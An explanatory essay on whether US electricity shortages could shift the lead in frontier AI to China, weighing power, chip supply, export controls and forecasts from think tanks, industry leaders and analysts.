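# Could US power shortages hand the lead in frontier AI to China?

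## The claim and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot trail them by some months. The models run in data centers, which are large halls of specialized chips. A single data center can draw as much electricity as a city. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, put this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest US technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP.

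All of that equipment needs power, and the US grid grows slowly. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, while the United States adds tens. Since 2024, analysts, company heads and officials have argued over whether this difference could give China the lead in frontier AI.

### Who is first, and when

The claim is that a US power shortage may change who first reaches a given level of AI capability, but may have much less effect on when anyone first reaches it.

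The reasoning depends on two quantities. The lag is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US models. The delay is the number of months by which a power shortage sets back the US frontier. Suppose, with invented dates, that US developers would reach some level of capability in January 2030 and Chinese developers would reach it in July, a lag of six months. With a four-month delay, US developers reach that level in May and are still first, but four months later than they would have been. With a twelve-month delay, they reach it in January 2031, after Chinese developers have reached it in July 2030. The level is then first reached only six months later than it would have been without the shortage. However long the delay, it postpones the date when someone first reaches the level by no more than the lag, because Chinese developers reach it by then.

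That ceiling holds only if Chinese developers stay on schedule while the United States stalls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* shaped much of this debate, thought Chinese developers would rely heavily on US work. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he described China's path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms" and pointed to Yi-34B, a Chinese model with essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. The more Chinese labs borrow, the more a US delay slows them too, and the further the date moves.

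"First" also implies a finish line. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has none, because progress is continuous and competitors copy it. It adds that the US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Aschenbrenner argued nearly the opposite, that a lead of just months could decide the military balance if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. The question about power doesn't depend on who is right, but it must specify a level of capability, because the country that reaches one level first may not be the first to reach the next.

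### From electricity to capability

A data center gets its electricity from the public grid or from power plants on its own site, called on-site generation. The electricity runs the AI chips and the equipment that cools and connects them. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the on-paper performance of a single H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of cooling, networking and storage, according to an estimate Aschenbrenner used in another chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. In his own rough calculations he assumed 1,000 watts per H100e, so one gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, would run about a million H100e. *AI energy use*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, so after two years new chips do about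 twice the work on the same gigawatt.

Chips and electricity provide compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI models. Developers use it for training, for the experiments that precede training, and for serving users. More compute has brought more capable models, but algorithms matter too, so a country with more compute can still have a weaker model. Aschenbrenner credited algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and guessed that within a few years the US advantage in them might be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten times larger.

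The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has published a paper that claims a much stronger link between power and AI capability. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues that AI capability scales with the growth in available power multiplied by efficiency gains across hardware, software and operations. The formula leaves out how many chips a country can obtain, so it fits the United States, whose companies are allowed to buy the best chips, better than it fits China.

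A chip without power sits idle, and power without chips trains nothing. The compute a country can use is the smaller of two numbers:

compute in use = min(chips in hand, power available ÷ power per chip)

If each chip draws 1,000 watts, a country with two million H100e and 1 GW to power them can run only one million. Another million chips would add no compute, while another 0.5 GW would power 500,000 of the idle ones. A country with one million H100e and 5 GW available would have 4 GW left over after running every chip, so ten more gigawatts of power plants would add no compute.

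Most of the dispute is over whether power or chips are the tighter limit on computing capacity in each country. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint in the United States. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", after the barrel that holds water only up to its lowest board. On the other side, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem* (2025) argues that even with unlimited power, China would still face serious deficits in the number and quality of its chips. The two sides can both be right, in which case the outcome depends on how tight each constraint is and how soon each country can loosen its own.

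Power can also make up, to a small extent, for the quality of chips, but not for their number. A less efficient chip needs more watts for the same work, so cheap and plentiful power makes inferior chips worth running. China's energy subsidies fit that pattern. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China Will Win the Global AI Race*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the subsidies have cut data centers' energy bills by up to half, and links them to the use of domestic chips. US companies can partly offset scarce power by spending more. Chips at the leading data centers cost roughly ten times as much as power, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a company with idle chips will pay a large premium for electricity.

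A US "power shortage" therefore mostly means that data centers must wait for electricity. The industry measures this wait as speed-to-power, the time before a site has usable electricity. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that transmission lines alone can take four to eight years in advanced economies. A data center can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site. It can also get connected faster through demand response, in which it agrees to cut its power use during the few hours when the grid is under strain.

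### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and kinds of capacity

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity flows, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total amount over time. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 TWh in a year, since a year has 8,760 hours. At 10 GW, it would use 87.6 TWh, close to what Washington state consumes in a year, according to Aschenbrenner. US power plants produce somewhat more than 4,000 TWh a year. China's produced 10,600 TWh in 2025, or 2.4 times the US figure, according to Yew and Wen.

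AI still uses little electricity compared with those totals. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Running at full capacity for a year, they would use about 260 TWh, or around 2.5 percent of Chinese generation. Neither country is short of energy on that scale. The difficulty in the United States is getting enough power to particular sites within a year or two, and the sites keep growing. The size of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

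Comparisons between the two countries usually give installed capacity, the most power that plants could produce at full output. That figure can mislead for data centers, which need as much power on a windless winter evening as at noon in June. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* explains that operators run them day and night, as near full load as they can, to earn back the cost of the equipment. A more useful measure for them is effective capacity, the part of installed capacity that planners count on at peak demand. It is a large share of installed capacity for nuclear, coal and gas, and a small share for solar and wind.

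If a country adds 100 GW of gas and 200 GW of solar, its installed capacity rises by 300 GW. By the rough ratios in Epoch AI's analysis, its effective capacity rises by only about 120 GW, with 80 from the gas and 40 from the solar. Batteries narrow this gap but add cost. China plans to get two-thirds of its new capacity for 2026 to 2030 from renewables, so its headline totals greatly overstate the effective capacity it will add. US totals do too, since the country installed about 40 GW of solar in 2024.

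### Three meanings of leadership

People who say that a country "leads" in AI may mean that the developer with the best model is from that country, that the chips are located there, or that its government has legal power over the chips and the company that uses them.

If a US company develops a model at a data center in Texas, the developer, the location and the government with legal power over the model are all American. That changes when companies go abroad for electricity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the example of Scala, a US-owned firm that proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil to serve AI demand that the United States could not power. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to build data centers in that region. A US model from such a site would be American by developer and Brazilian or Emirati by location. Two governments would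 share legal power over it, because the host country could regulate or seize the building and the United States could set conditions on the chips and on the US firm.

Aschenbrenner put the most weight on location. He compared having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, but having a data center abroad to storing finished nuclear weapons there, because the host country could seize the site or steal the model. Anthropic has described a different combination in a scenario for 2028, where China uses "American compute" to catch up with or overtake the United States. In that scenario, the developers are Chinese and use chips that US policy might have withheld.

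These distinctions matter because a US power shortage would first affect where companies put their chips. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world total in May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures, and that share will fall if US companies build elsewhere. Those companies could still have the best models, in which case the United States would have lost some control but China would not have gained the lead. For a Chinese developer to move ahead, the shortage would have to slow US developers wherever they build, which is much harder to bring about. The lag between US and Chinese models likewise compares developers, not the locations of their chips.

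### What export controls restrict

Export controls are US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and memory to Chinese firms, and those firms' use of chips rented in other countries. Limits on finished chips stop Chinese companies from buying what their US rivals buy. Limits on machines make it hard for Chinese factories to produce equivalents; the most important machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that China makes in small quantities, so an HBM shortage can hold back a chip even when Chinese factories can make its processor. Tom's Hardware's *China is going to win the AI race* reported that in November 2025 the White House was blocking exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while China barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. The rules change often,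 and these limits have shifted since. US chip controls affect only the chip term of the formula, because they don't limit how many power plants China can build.

### Where the argument came from

The best-known version of the argument is in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extended the trend in the largest training clusters from about 10 megawatts in 2022 to 1 GW around 2026 and 100 GW around 2030, which would be more than a fifth of US electricity production. He concluded that power would be a tighter constraint than chips. China had built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States had, and he thought it could make adequate AI chips with older, 7-nanometer technology. He estimated that the United States had enough natural gas to power even the 100 GW cluster, and he called the obstacles "entirely self-made". His forecast about power has held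 up well. Dubach observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that it became the industry consensus, with waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. His view that China could make adequate chips is still disputed.

In September 2025 OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* called the difference between Chinese and US power growth the "electron gap". In October the company's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), urged the White House to set a target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. Days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "China is going to win the AI race". Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*, lists Western cynicism and export restrictions among Huang's reasons, and Gizmodo quotes Huang as saying of Chinese electricity, "Power is free". By December Huang had qualified his prediction. In a public interview, transcribed in CSIS's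 *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he complained that the headline had left out the foundation of his point. He said China was ahead in energy and speed of construction, while the United States was generations ahead in chips and perhaps six months ahead in models.

Both companies had something to gain. OpenAI wanted faster permits for its data centers. Huang had long called the chip ban a failure, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to nearly zero at the time. The capacity figures they cited come largely from public statistics and don't depend on either company's credibility. The claim that more generating capacity leads to AI leadership needs separate evidence, and prominent people continue to make it. Yew and Wen reported in November 2026 that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest US data centers,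 had predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

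## The case that electricity will move the lead to China

Pieces of this argument appear in letters to the White House, testimony to Congress, interviews and policy papers. Most of the people who make it state only part of it. In its strongest form it runs:

1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. Electricity, more than chips, limits how much compute US companies can run.
3. New power in the United States takes longer to build than new chips take to make.
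4. China has electricity to spare.
5. China will in time have enough chips to use it.
6. So Chinese compute will overtake US compute, and the lead in frontier AI will move with it.

A US power shortage alone would only slow the United States. China can't use its spare electricity for frontier AI until it has enough chips, so the argument depends most on the premise that China's chip supply will catch up. That is also the argument's most speculative premise.

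### Why power would hold back the United States

Most Americans who make this argument assume that compute drives capability. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), prepared for a House committee, the former Google chief executive predicted that AI systems would learn from data they had generated themselves, first in mathematics and programming, "relying only on electricity to advance". Compute would then matter more, because a shortage of human-made data would no longer hold the systems back. Schmidt warned that without a much larger grid, energy would become the "Achilles heel" of US ambitions in AI.

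Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts less weight on compute. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms. He thinks this also favors China, which he estimates has half the world's AI researchers. But if he is right, extra gigawatts would do less to put China ahead than they would if compute mattered most.

CSIS's paper on the electricity bottleneck cites the behavior of data center developers as evidence that power limits US compute. It reports that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. In Memphis, xAI rented mobile gas generators because the wait for the grid was too long, even though their unit cost is far higher than a large power plant's. The paper also explains why the shortage came on so suddenly. US electricity use hardly grew for about two decades, so it did little harm that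 effective capacity stagnated as wind and solar farms replaced coal plants. But this left no spare capacity for data centers.

Elon Musk made the same claim as a forecast at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew about 4 percent a year. He predicted that "very soon, maybe even later this year", companies would be making more chips than they could turn on, except in China. But Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers and chip factories, said in another 2026 interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were both telling suppliers they were short of chips. A cloud company can lack the power to run its chips while an AI developer is short of chips, so the premise fits some companies better than others.

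Power infrastructure is slow to build. OpenAI's letter to the White House cites a Midwest transmission line that took 13 years to complete. CSIS found that builders can put up a gas plant in as little as a year, but turbine makers had such large backlogs in 2025 that a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. Chips seem faster to get, at least for a buyer. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that a customer who wanted $100 billion worth of computing equipment could simply order it.

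### The "electron gap" and China's surplus

By OpenAI's figures, China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, a difference OpenAI calls the "electron gap." OpenAI's September 2025 paper reports that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. Lehane writes in his letter that the United States "cannot maintain its AI advantage" if the gap persists. The company's public post about the letter, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, describes the gap only as putting US leadership at risk.

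Those capacity figures cover each country's whole economy. OpenAI's data center program, Stargate, had a total commitment of 10 GW, a tenth of what Lehane asked the US to build every year. His target also allowed for retiring power plants and ordinary demand. The electron gap is good evidence of how fast each country can build, but much weaker evidence of how much power an AI company in either country can get.

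Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote after touring China's AI industry in 2025 that people there considered power a "solved problem". *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, quotes both Ma and David Fishman, who studies Chinese electricity. Fishman said China keeps far more capacity than it needs and sees data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply". He said the country could run idle coal plants if renewables fell behind demand. He attributed China's advantage over the US to finance. US investors want their money back within three to five years, but power projects can take a decade to build and pay off. The Chinese state pays for capacity before anyone needs it.

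That article's headline adds that "the race may already be over", but Fishman's quoted remarks are about energy infrastructure, and Ma told *Fortune* that she was no energy expert. She later narrowed her claim in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, writing that China had solved the power problem "at least for the near term" and that its difficulty was now its own inefficient chips, which need far more electricity for the same work.

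Musk overstates China's surplus. investingLive reports that he expected China to reach about three times US electricity output by 2026. The ratio was 2.4 in 2025, so it would have had to rise by a quarter in one year. The premise still holds, because China needs only enough spare power for its data centers, and 2.4 times US output leaves plenty for that.

### The Chinese version is about price

Commentators in China often focus instead on the price of AI services, which companies sell by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Li, in the *Global Times*, describes China's strengths as "cheaper power, cheaper inference and faster rollout at home". Inference means running a finished model for customers. Li reports that in August 2026 two cities in Inner Mongolia with plenty of wind and sun signed 13 projects worth $20.3 billion, including computing centers and "token factories".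 The companies are betting that computing beside cheap power will lower the cost of inference and help Chinese models sell abroad.

*The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The program moves model training and data storage to the western provinces, where a data center costs 50 to 70 percent as much to build and run as in the east. Services that need an instant response stay near their users.

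Andy Xie, an economist in Shanghai, takes the idea furthest. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, Xie (2026) argues that models are becoming a commodity, like steel or aluminium. He expects that buyers will soon choose by price, and that the price will depend on electricity, which he considers the main cost. OpenAI's paper quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar point: "The cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy."

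Xie's claim could be true even if every frontier model came from California, because a Chinese company might win most of the world's customers with a cheap model that trails the best by a year. It could also be false while China led, if a Chinese laboratory built the best model in the world and charged more for it than its US rivals do. Prices and market shares would test Xie's claim, whereas the frontier lead depends on who builds the more capable models first. Xie thinks the frontier matters little, since he sees little value in owning any model, "whether frontier or not". But market share can affect the frontier lead, because AI developers pay for new compute partly out of what they earn from services. A US company that lost its customers to cheaper Chinese rivals would have less to spend on its next model.

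The price claim is also weak because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI estimates that chips cost ten times as much as power, so halving the price of electricity would cut the combined bill by less than 5 percent. Chinese chips also need more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as a contemporary Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, according to a Weijin Research analysis translated in Ma's post. Subsidized power in China's computing hubs costs about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against an average of 9.1 cents for US industry. At those prices, a Chinese operator using the Huawei system would pay about 40 percent more for electricity than a US operator running the same computation on the Nvidia system.

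The Chinese bill would equal the American one if power in China cost a little under 4 cents. Xie estimates that Chinese solar costs about 2 cents for a data center next to the panels. At that price, the Chinese bill would be about half the American one. But panels produce nothing at night, and the batteries or other power plants that keep the data center running add to the price.

### What the speakers stand to gain

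Many of these speakers would profit if governments believed them. In his letter, Lehane asks for tax credits that would cover AI data centers and for quicker permits under the clean air and clean water laws. In its September paper, OpenAI asks for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy US-made chips. It also asks the government to secure turbines and transformers through the Defense Production Act, a law that can give chosen buyers priority. Musk told the Davos audience that SpaceX and Tesla were working toward making 100 GW of solar equipment a year, and that SpaceX would launch solar-powered data centers into orbit. A shortage of power on the ground makes both businesses more attractive. Ma's post advertises trips to China for investors, including five days devoted to its energy industry.

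Huang wants to sell chips to China. It helps him if US officials believe that China already has plenty, because export controls would then seem to reduce Nvidia's sales without achieving anything. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that when he said China would win, he was objecting to the prospect of "50 new regulations" from US states as well as to Chinese energy subsidies. The *Global Times* and *Beijing Review* belong to the Chinese state, which would like the export controls to look futile.

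These interests don't make the argument wrong. OpenAI would want quick permits whether or not the country was short of power, so its request isn't evidence either way. Companies waiting for electricity also know more about the wait than most outsiders do. But an interest is a good reason to discount claims that rest on the speaker's word alone, and to look for what the speaker has left out. OpenAI's capacity figures are public, so they don't rest on its word alone. "Watt's Law", a CSIS paper for which CSIS reports no direct sponsor, also concludes that power limits US compute. Huang's account of China's chips has much less support. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him how many chips Huawei had shipped, he answered "A ton. Millions" and cited no source.

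### Whether China's chips will catch up

Musk says in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026) that China will have the most power and "probably will have more chips", because it will "figure out the chips". According to the summary site Stellar Moments, he reasons that shrinking a chip's circuits brings a smaller gain each time. A country stuck with older factories therefore loses less with each new generation.

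Huang's defense is that electricity can make up for inferior chips. AI work divides easily among many processors, so a country with abundant power can run four or ten times as many weak ones. He told Dwarkesh Patel that China's 7-nanometer chips were about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most current models. He said efficiency matters in the United States because power is scarce there, and that someone with free power doesn't need to care about it. CSIS's "Watt's Law" makes the point more carefully. It calls export controls a way to buy time and says they weaken from "hard stops" into "cost taxes" if China builds its own AI hardware, even hardware that does less per chip.

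Dylan Patel's account of how chips work together suggests that adding more chips may not make up for weaker ones. Data moves about ten times more slowly between chips in a rack than within a chip, and about ten times more slowly again between racks. Every extra chip adds to that traffic. When Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips ran the same two Chinese models at high speed, Blackwell performed about twenty times better, although its raw calculating speed is only two or three times higher. Comparing chip counts, or even calculations per second, can therefore greatly understate the gap between weak and strong hardware.

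The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang tries to have it both ways by claiming that Nvidia's chips are far better than China's and that China's are entirely sufficient. The two claims are compatible if "sufficient" means enough to train a dangerous model, which is what Huang was discussing. Huang said in the same interview that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else. A country can have enough compute to build powerful AI and still have much less than its rival, but China would need more than the United States to take the lead through compute.

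Huang offered an argument for that at CSIS in December 2025. He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent. If China starts with a tenth of US computing power, an estimate Dwarkesh Patel has cited, it would catch up in about five years at those rates. But these are growth rates for whole chip industries, and AI developers are expanding much faster. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2025 to 10 GW two years later, so a Chinese rival that doubled every year would fall further behind.

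In its strongest form, the argument is that a US power shortage could change that calculation. If OpenAI cannot get 10 GW of power, its growth slows, and China's steady doubling starts to close the gap.

The case still depends on how soon China can make enough chips. It assumes that power takes longer to build than chips, which is true when chips can be bought from existing factories. But China needs new factories and the machines to equip them, and these take longer to build than power. Dylan Patel calls power a "really simple supply chain" compared with the one for those machines. All of China's 7-nanometer production uses equipment from the Dutch company ASML. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make perhaps 100 of its own older, deep-ultraviolet machines a year, while ASML already makes hundreds. He thinks China will also have working extreme-ultraviolet machines by then, but only a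 few. ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines of that type to mass production.

Dylan Patel is optimistic about China's chances over five to ten years. If AI advances slowly and the huge US investments earn poor returns, he expects China to outbuild the United States. Dwarkesh Patel summarized this as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". If Dylan Patel's dates are right, a US power shortage that ended by 2030 would come too early to give China the AI lead through compute, because China would still be short of chips.

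## The case that chips keep the lead in the United States, and for how long

If China stays short of advanced chips, its spare electricity can't give it the lead, however badly the US grid performs. Many analysts accept this but disagree about how long it will hold. Some think US companies will pay for the power they need, while China can't get the chips because no one is allowed to sell them to it. Others think this is true only until about 2030.

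In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that the American lead in AI rests on "one foundation", access to advanced computing power. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He points out that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the difference mainly to the chips that Chinese companies can't get. Lower AI revenue in China could also explain some of it.

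China has plenty of money for chips, but money helps with only some of the obstacles. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) report that fewer than half of the 7-nanometer chips made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are usable, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC. The Chinese state can pay for that waste, but it can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and ASML has almost no competitors. Nvidia's software also had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's, which developers call unstable and badly documented. Blablová and Rahman expect these problems to hold China back for "at least the rest of the decade", unless export controls weaken or China solves several of the problems in record time.

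### Epoch AI's argument about US power

Epoch AI made the matching argument about electricity in December 2025. It begins by attributing the long stagnation of US power supply to flat demand, though many people blame regulation. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices barely moved in twenty years, and they should have climbed if customers had wanted much more power than the industry could build.

The price record is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about how fast the industry can grow now, after decades without practice. Epoch AI assumes AI will need 100 GW by 2030, about a tenth of US peak capacity. Meeting that would take growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, which the country last managed in the 1980s. Dylan Patel is optimistic about US power, but he says just going from zero growth to 2 percent "was so hard for America to do". Prices have also started to rise. In Dwarkesh Patel's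 *China is killing the US on energy* (2025), a podcast interview, the solar advocate Casey Handmer mentions a recent auction at PJM, the largest US grid operator, that produced "unsustainably high prices" for consumers.

Chips cost ten times as much as the power to run them. Epoch AI points out that if the price of electricity tripled, it would still cost far less than the chips. The combined bill would rise by about 18 percent.

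Dylan Patel's figures show why a company would overpay for generators if doing so got a data center running six months sooner. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thinks data center owners could accept $3,500, which would add $2 billion for a 1 GW site. Building and equipping that site costs roughly $50 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes a tenth of its life, or about $5 billion.

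Handmer goes much further, saying that AI companies "don't care about the cost of power" and could absorb a hundredfold increase by adding $10 to a $100 subscription. His example assumes that a customer pays about a hundred times what the service costs to provide. Actual margins are far thinner. In March 2026 Dylan Patel put Anthropic's annual revenue at $20 billion and its compute costs at $13 billion to $14 billion. If electricity is a tenth of those costs, tripling its price would cost Anthropic another $2.7 billion a year, which it could probably bear. A hundredfold increase would cost more than six times its revenue.

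Electricity's share of the cost may also grow. Dylan Patel thinks it could reach 30 percent if developers switch to cheaper chips and Nvidia's profit margins, now above 70 percent, fall. Even so, the industry has a lot of money to spend on power. The biggest US technology companies are spending $670 billion this year, almost four times the $179 billion that CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* gives for the power sector's investment in 2024.

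### Whether money shortens a queue

Power costs little compared with chips, so companies will offer a premium for it. Whether the premium gets them power sooner depends on what they are waiting for.

Buyers who pay more can often get turbines sooner by taking over somebody else's order, as Epoch AI expects AI companies to do. Dylan Patel describes investors who bought turbine capacity early and now charge extra to deploy it. These deals don't increase the supply of turbines, so the data center opens earlier but some utility or factory waits longer. Paying more helps less as AI's share of orders grows, because AI companies end up bidding against each other. AI already made up 65 percent of the most recent orders at Siemens.

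Buyers facing a long wait for one kind of generator can also choose another. By Epoch AI's figures, a large combined-cycle plant, the most efficient kind of gas plant, takes 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months, though versions derived from jet engines can cost over 50 percent more. One data center in New Jersey runs on ship engines. Dylan Patel's firm tracks more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment. When Dwarkesh Patel told him that the wait for one turbine part ran past 2030, he answered that there were plenty of other ways to make energy if buyers accepted lower efficiency.

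Spending more increases the total supply of turbines and workers only slowly. Handmer shares Dylan Patel's confidence in US power, but said in August 2025 that every turbine due before about 2030 was "spoken for". Manufacturers will add factories only if they believe the orders will last, and many are wary after earlier booms that ended badly. Training workers also takes time. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people on it at its peak. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the country has perhaps 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous" constraint. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple and factories in Asia to ship large sections of data centers already assembled.

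Money helps least with permits, because no company can lawfully pay for a faster one. One transmission line that Epoch AI mentions needed the approval of 1,700 landowners. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site or by moving to places with fewer rules, such as rural Texas. xAI installed gas turbines before it had permits for them, and Dylan Patel thinks that, after its regulatory troubles in Memphis, the company would choose Texas if it could start again. Demand response needs new rules too. PJM proposed that data centers volunteer for power cuts in emergencies, with compulsory cuts if too few did, and the technology companies objected.

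Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to build times. It doesn't show a calculation, but its lead times can be used to make a rough one. Suppose a data center takes a year to build, which is longer than Dylan Patel says is normal, and the developer orders generators on the first day. Small turbines would start running 6 to 12 months after the building was ready, and a combined-cycle plant two to three years after. So "months" is about right for a company that can get small turbines and is willing to pay for them. A company that must wait for a large plant or a grid connection would face a longer delay, while one that ordered small turbines a year before breaking ground would face none.

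A delay of months could still matter, because estimates of the US lead over China are also in months. Jensen Huang put the lead at perhaps six months. One late data center doesn't delay US frontier models by as long, since developers can train at other sites. But if many sites were late at once, a delay that is short by the power industry's standards could use up much of the lead.

Power shortages are still easier for the United States to relieve than chip shortages are for China. A US company that can't get one kind of generator can shorten its wait by buying another. China has no such substitute for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines, because only ASML makes them and it isn't allowed to sell them to China.

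### The view that the answer depends on when advanced AI arrives

China could eventually build those machines itself. If it does while the United States is still short of power, both halves of the argument fail.

In *AI 2027*, a research group called the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply within a few years. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, and the group responded with *Why America Wins* (2025), which estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15 percent. Even if China put most of its share into one national project, that project would have about 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading US company. The group doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028, because the need for power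 is "downstream of the need for AI chips".

The paper acknowledges that its argument about energy is "only as strong as our timelines", and that China "will be in a strong position" if AI progress doesn't accelerate until the 2030s. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls as loosely as it did in 2025, China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay that until the late 2030s. Because the date when China catches up in chips depends partly on US policy, a late arrival of advanced AI doesn't automatically favor China.

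Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put the same view more bluntly in a 2025 comment on the internet forum LessWrong. Posting as romeo in a discussion of Huawei's CloudMatrix, he was replying to a complaint that *AI 2027* ignored China's ability to make chips. Dean thought CloudMatrix made little difference before 2027, since it was about half as cost-efficient as US hardware and US companies were investing four to five times as much. After 2030, however, he gave China "a very serious chance of overtaking the US" in both compute and frontier AI. He thought that by then China might have EUV machines, and the United States would face worse power bottlenecks that China would not.

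Dean's later scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), estimates that China was about 15 years behind ASML in 2023. It assumes that China will now advance twice as fast as ASML did, because it has ASML machines to take apart, former ASML employees to hire and a record of cyberattacks on the company. On that schedule, China would become able to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines between 2030 and 2032. In the scenario, China has five times as much energy as the United States around 2029 but a fifth of the compute.

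In the story, AI systems don't surpass the best human programmers until 2032, and even then China takes the lead in only one of two branches. In the first branch, the systems improve themselves within months, while the United States is still ahead. In the second, the next stage takes about 18 months, and China overtakes the United States by making more compute, largely because it has more robots to build factories, though electricity also contributes. Dean wrote the story in three days, and after talking to experts he decided that his dates for Chinese chipmaking machines were too early. He now thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that China will have the machines by those dates.

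According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, China's own planners estimate that catching up in chip production will take ten years. In the meantime, they hope to stay within one or two years of US models and to gain more from applying AI.

Dwarkesh Patel had debated much of this with Handmer in August 2025. He asked why China wouldn't "win by default" if AI became a contest to build the most solar panels, batteries and chips. China made about twenty times as many solar panels as the United States, and he expected SMIC to catch up with TSMC over time. Handmer replied that chips were the key bottleneck and that the United States could copy solar factories within about two years. Dwarkesh Patel objected that such forecasts assumed an effort on the scale of a world war, which nobody was making.

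He also asked what would happen if China withheld solar panels and batteries, as the United States withholds chips. Handmer thought China would suffer more, since US solar manufacturing was only about five years behind while China could hardly make advanced chips. This argument gets weaker in the 2030s. Handmer expects US data centers to turn to solar because turbines will run out, and China may have its own advanced chips by then. China could then restrict solar exports when the United States needed them most and had less to withhold in return.

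If advanced AI arrives soon, new US power plants may come too late to affect who builds it first. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policies for chip factories and energy production matter over the next decade but not before 2028. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead.

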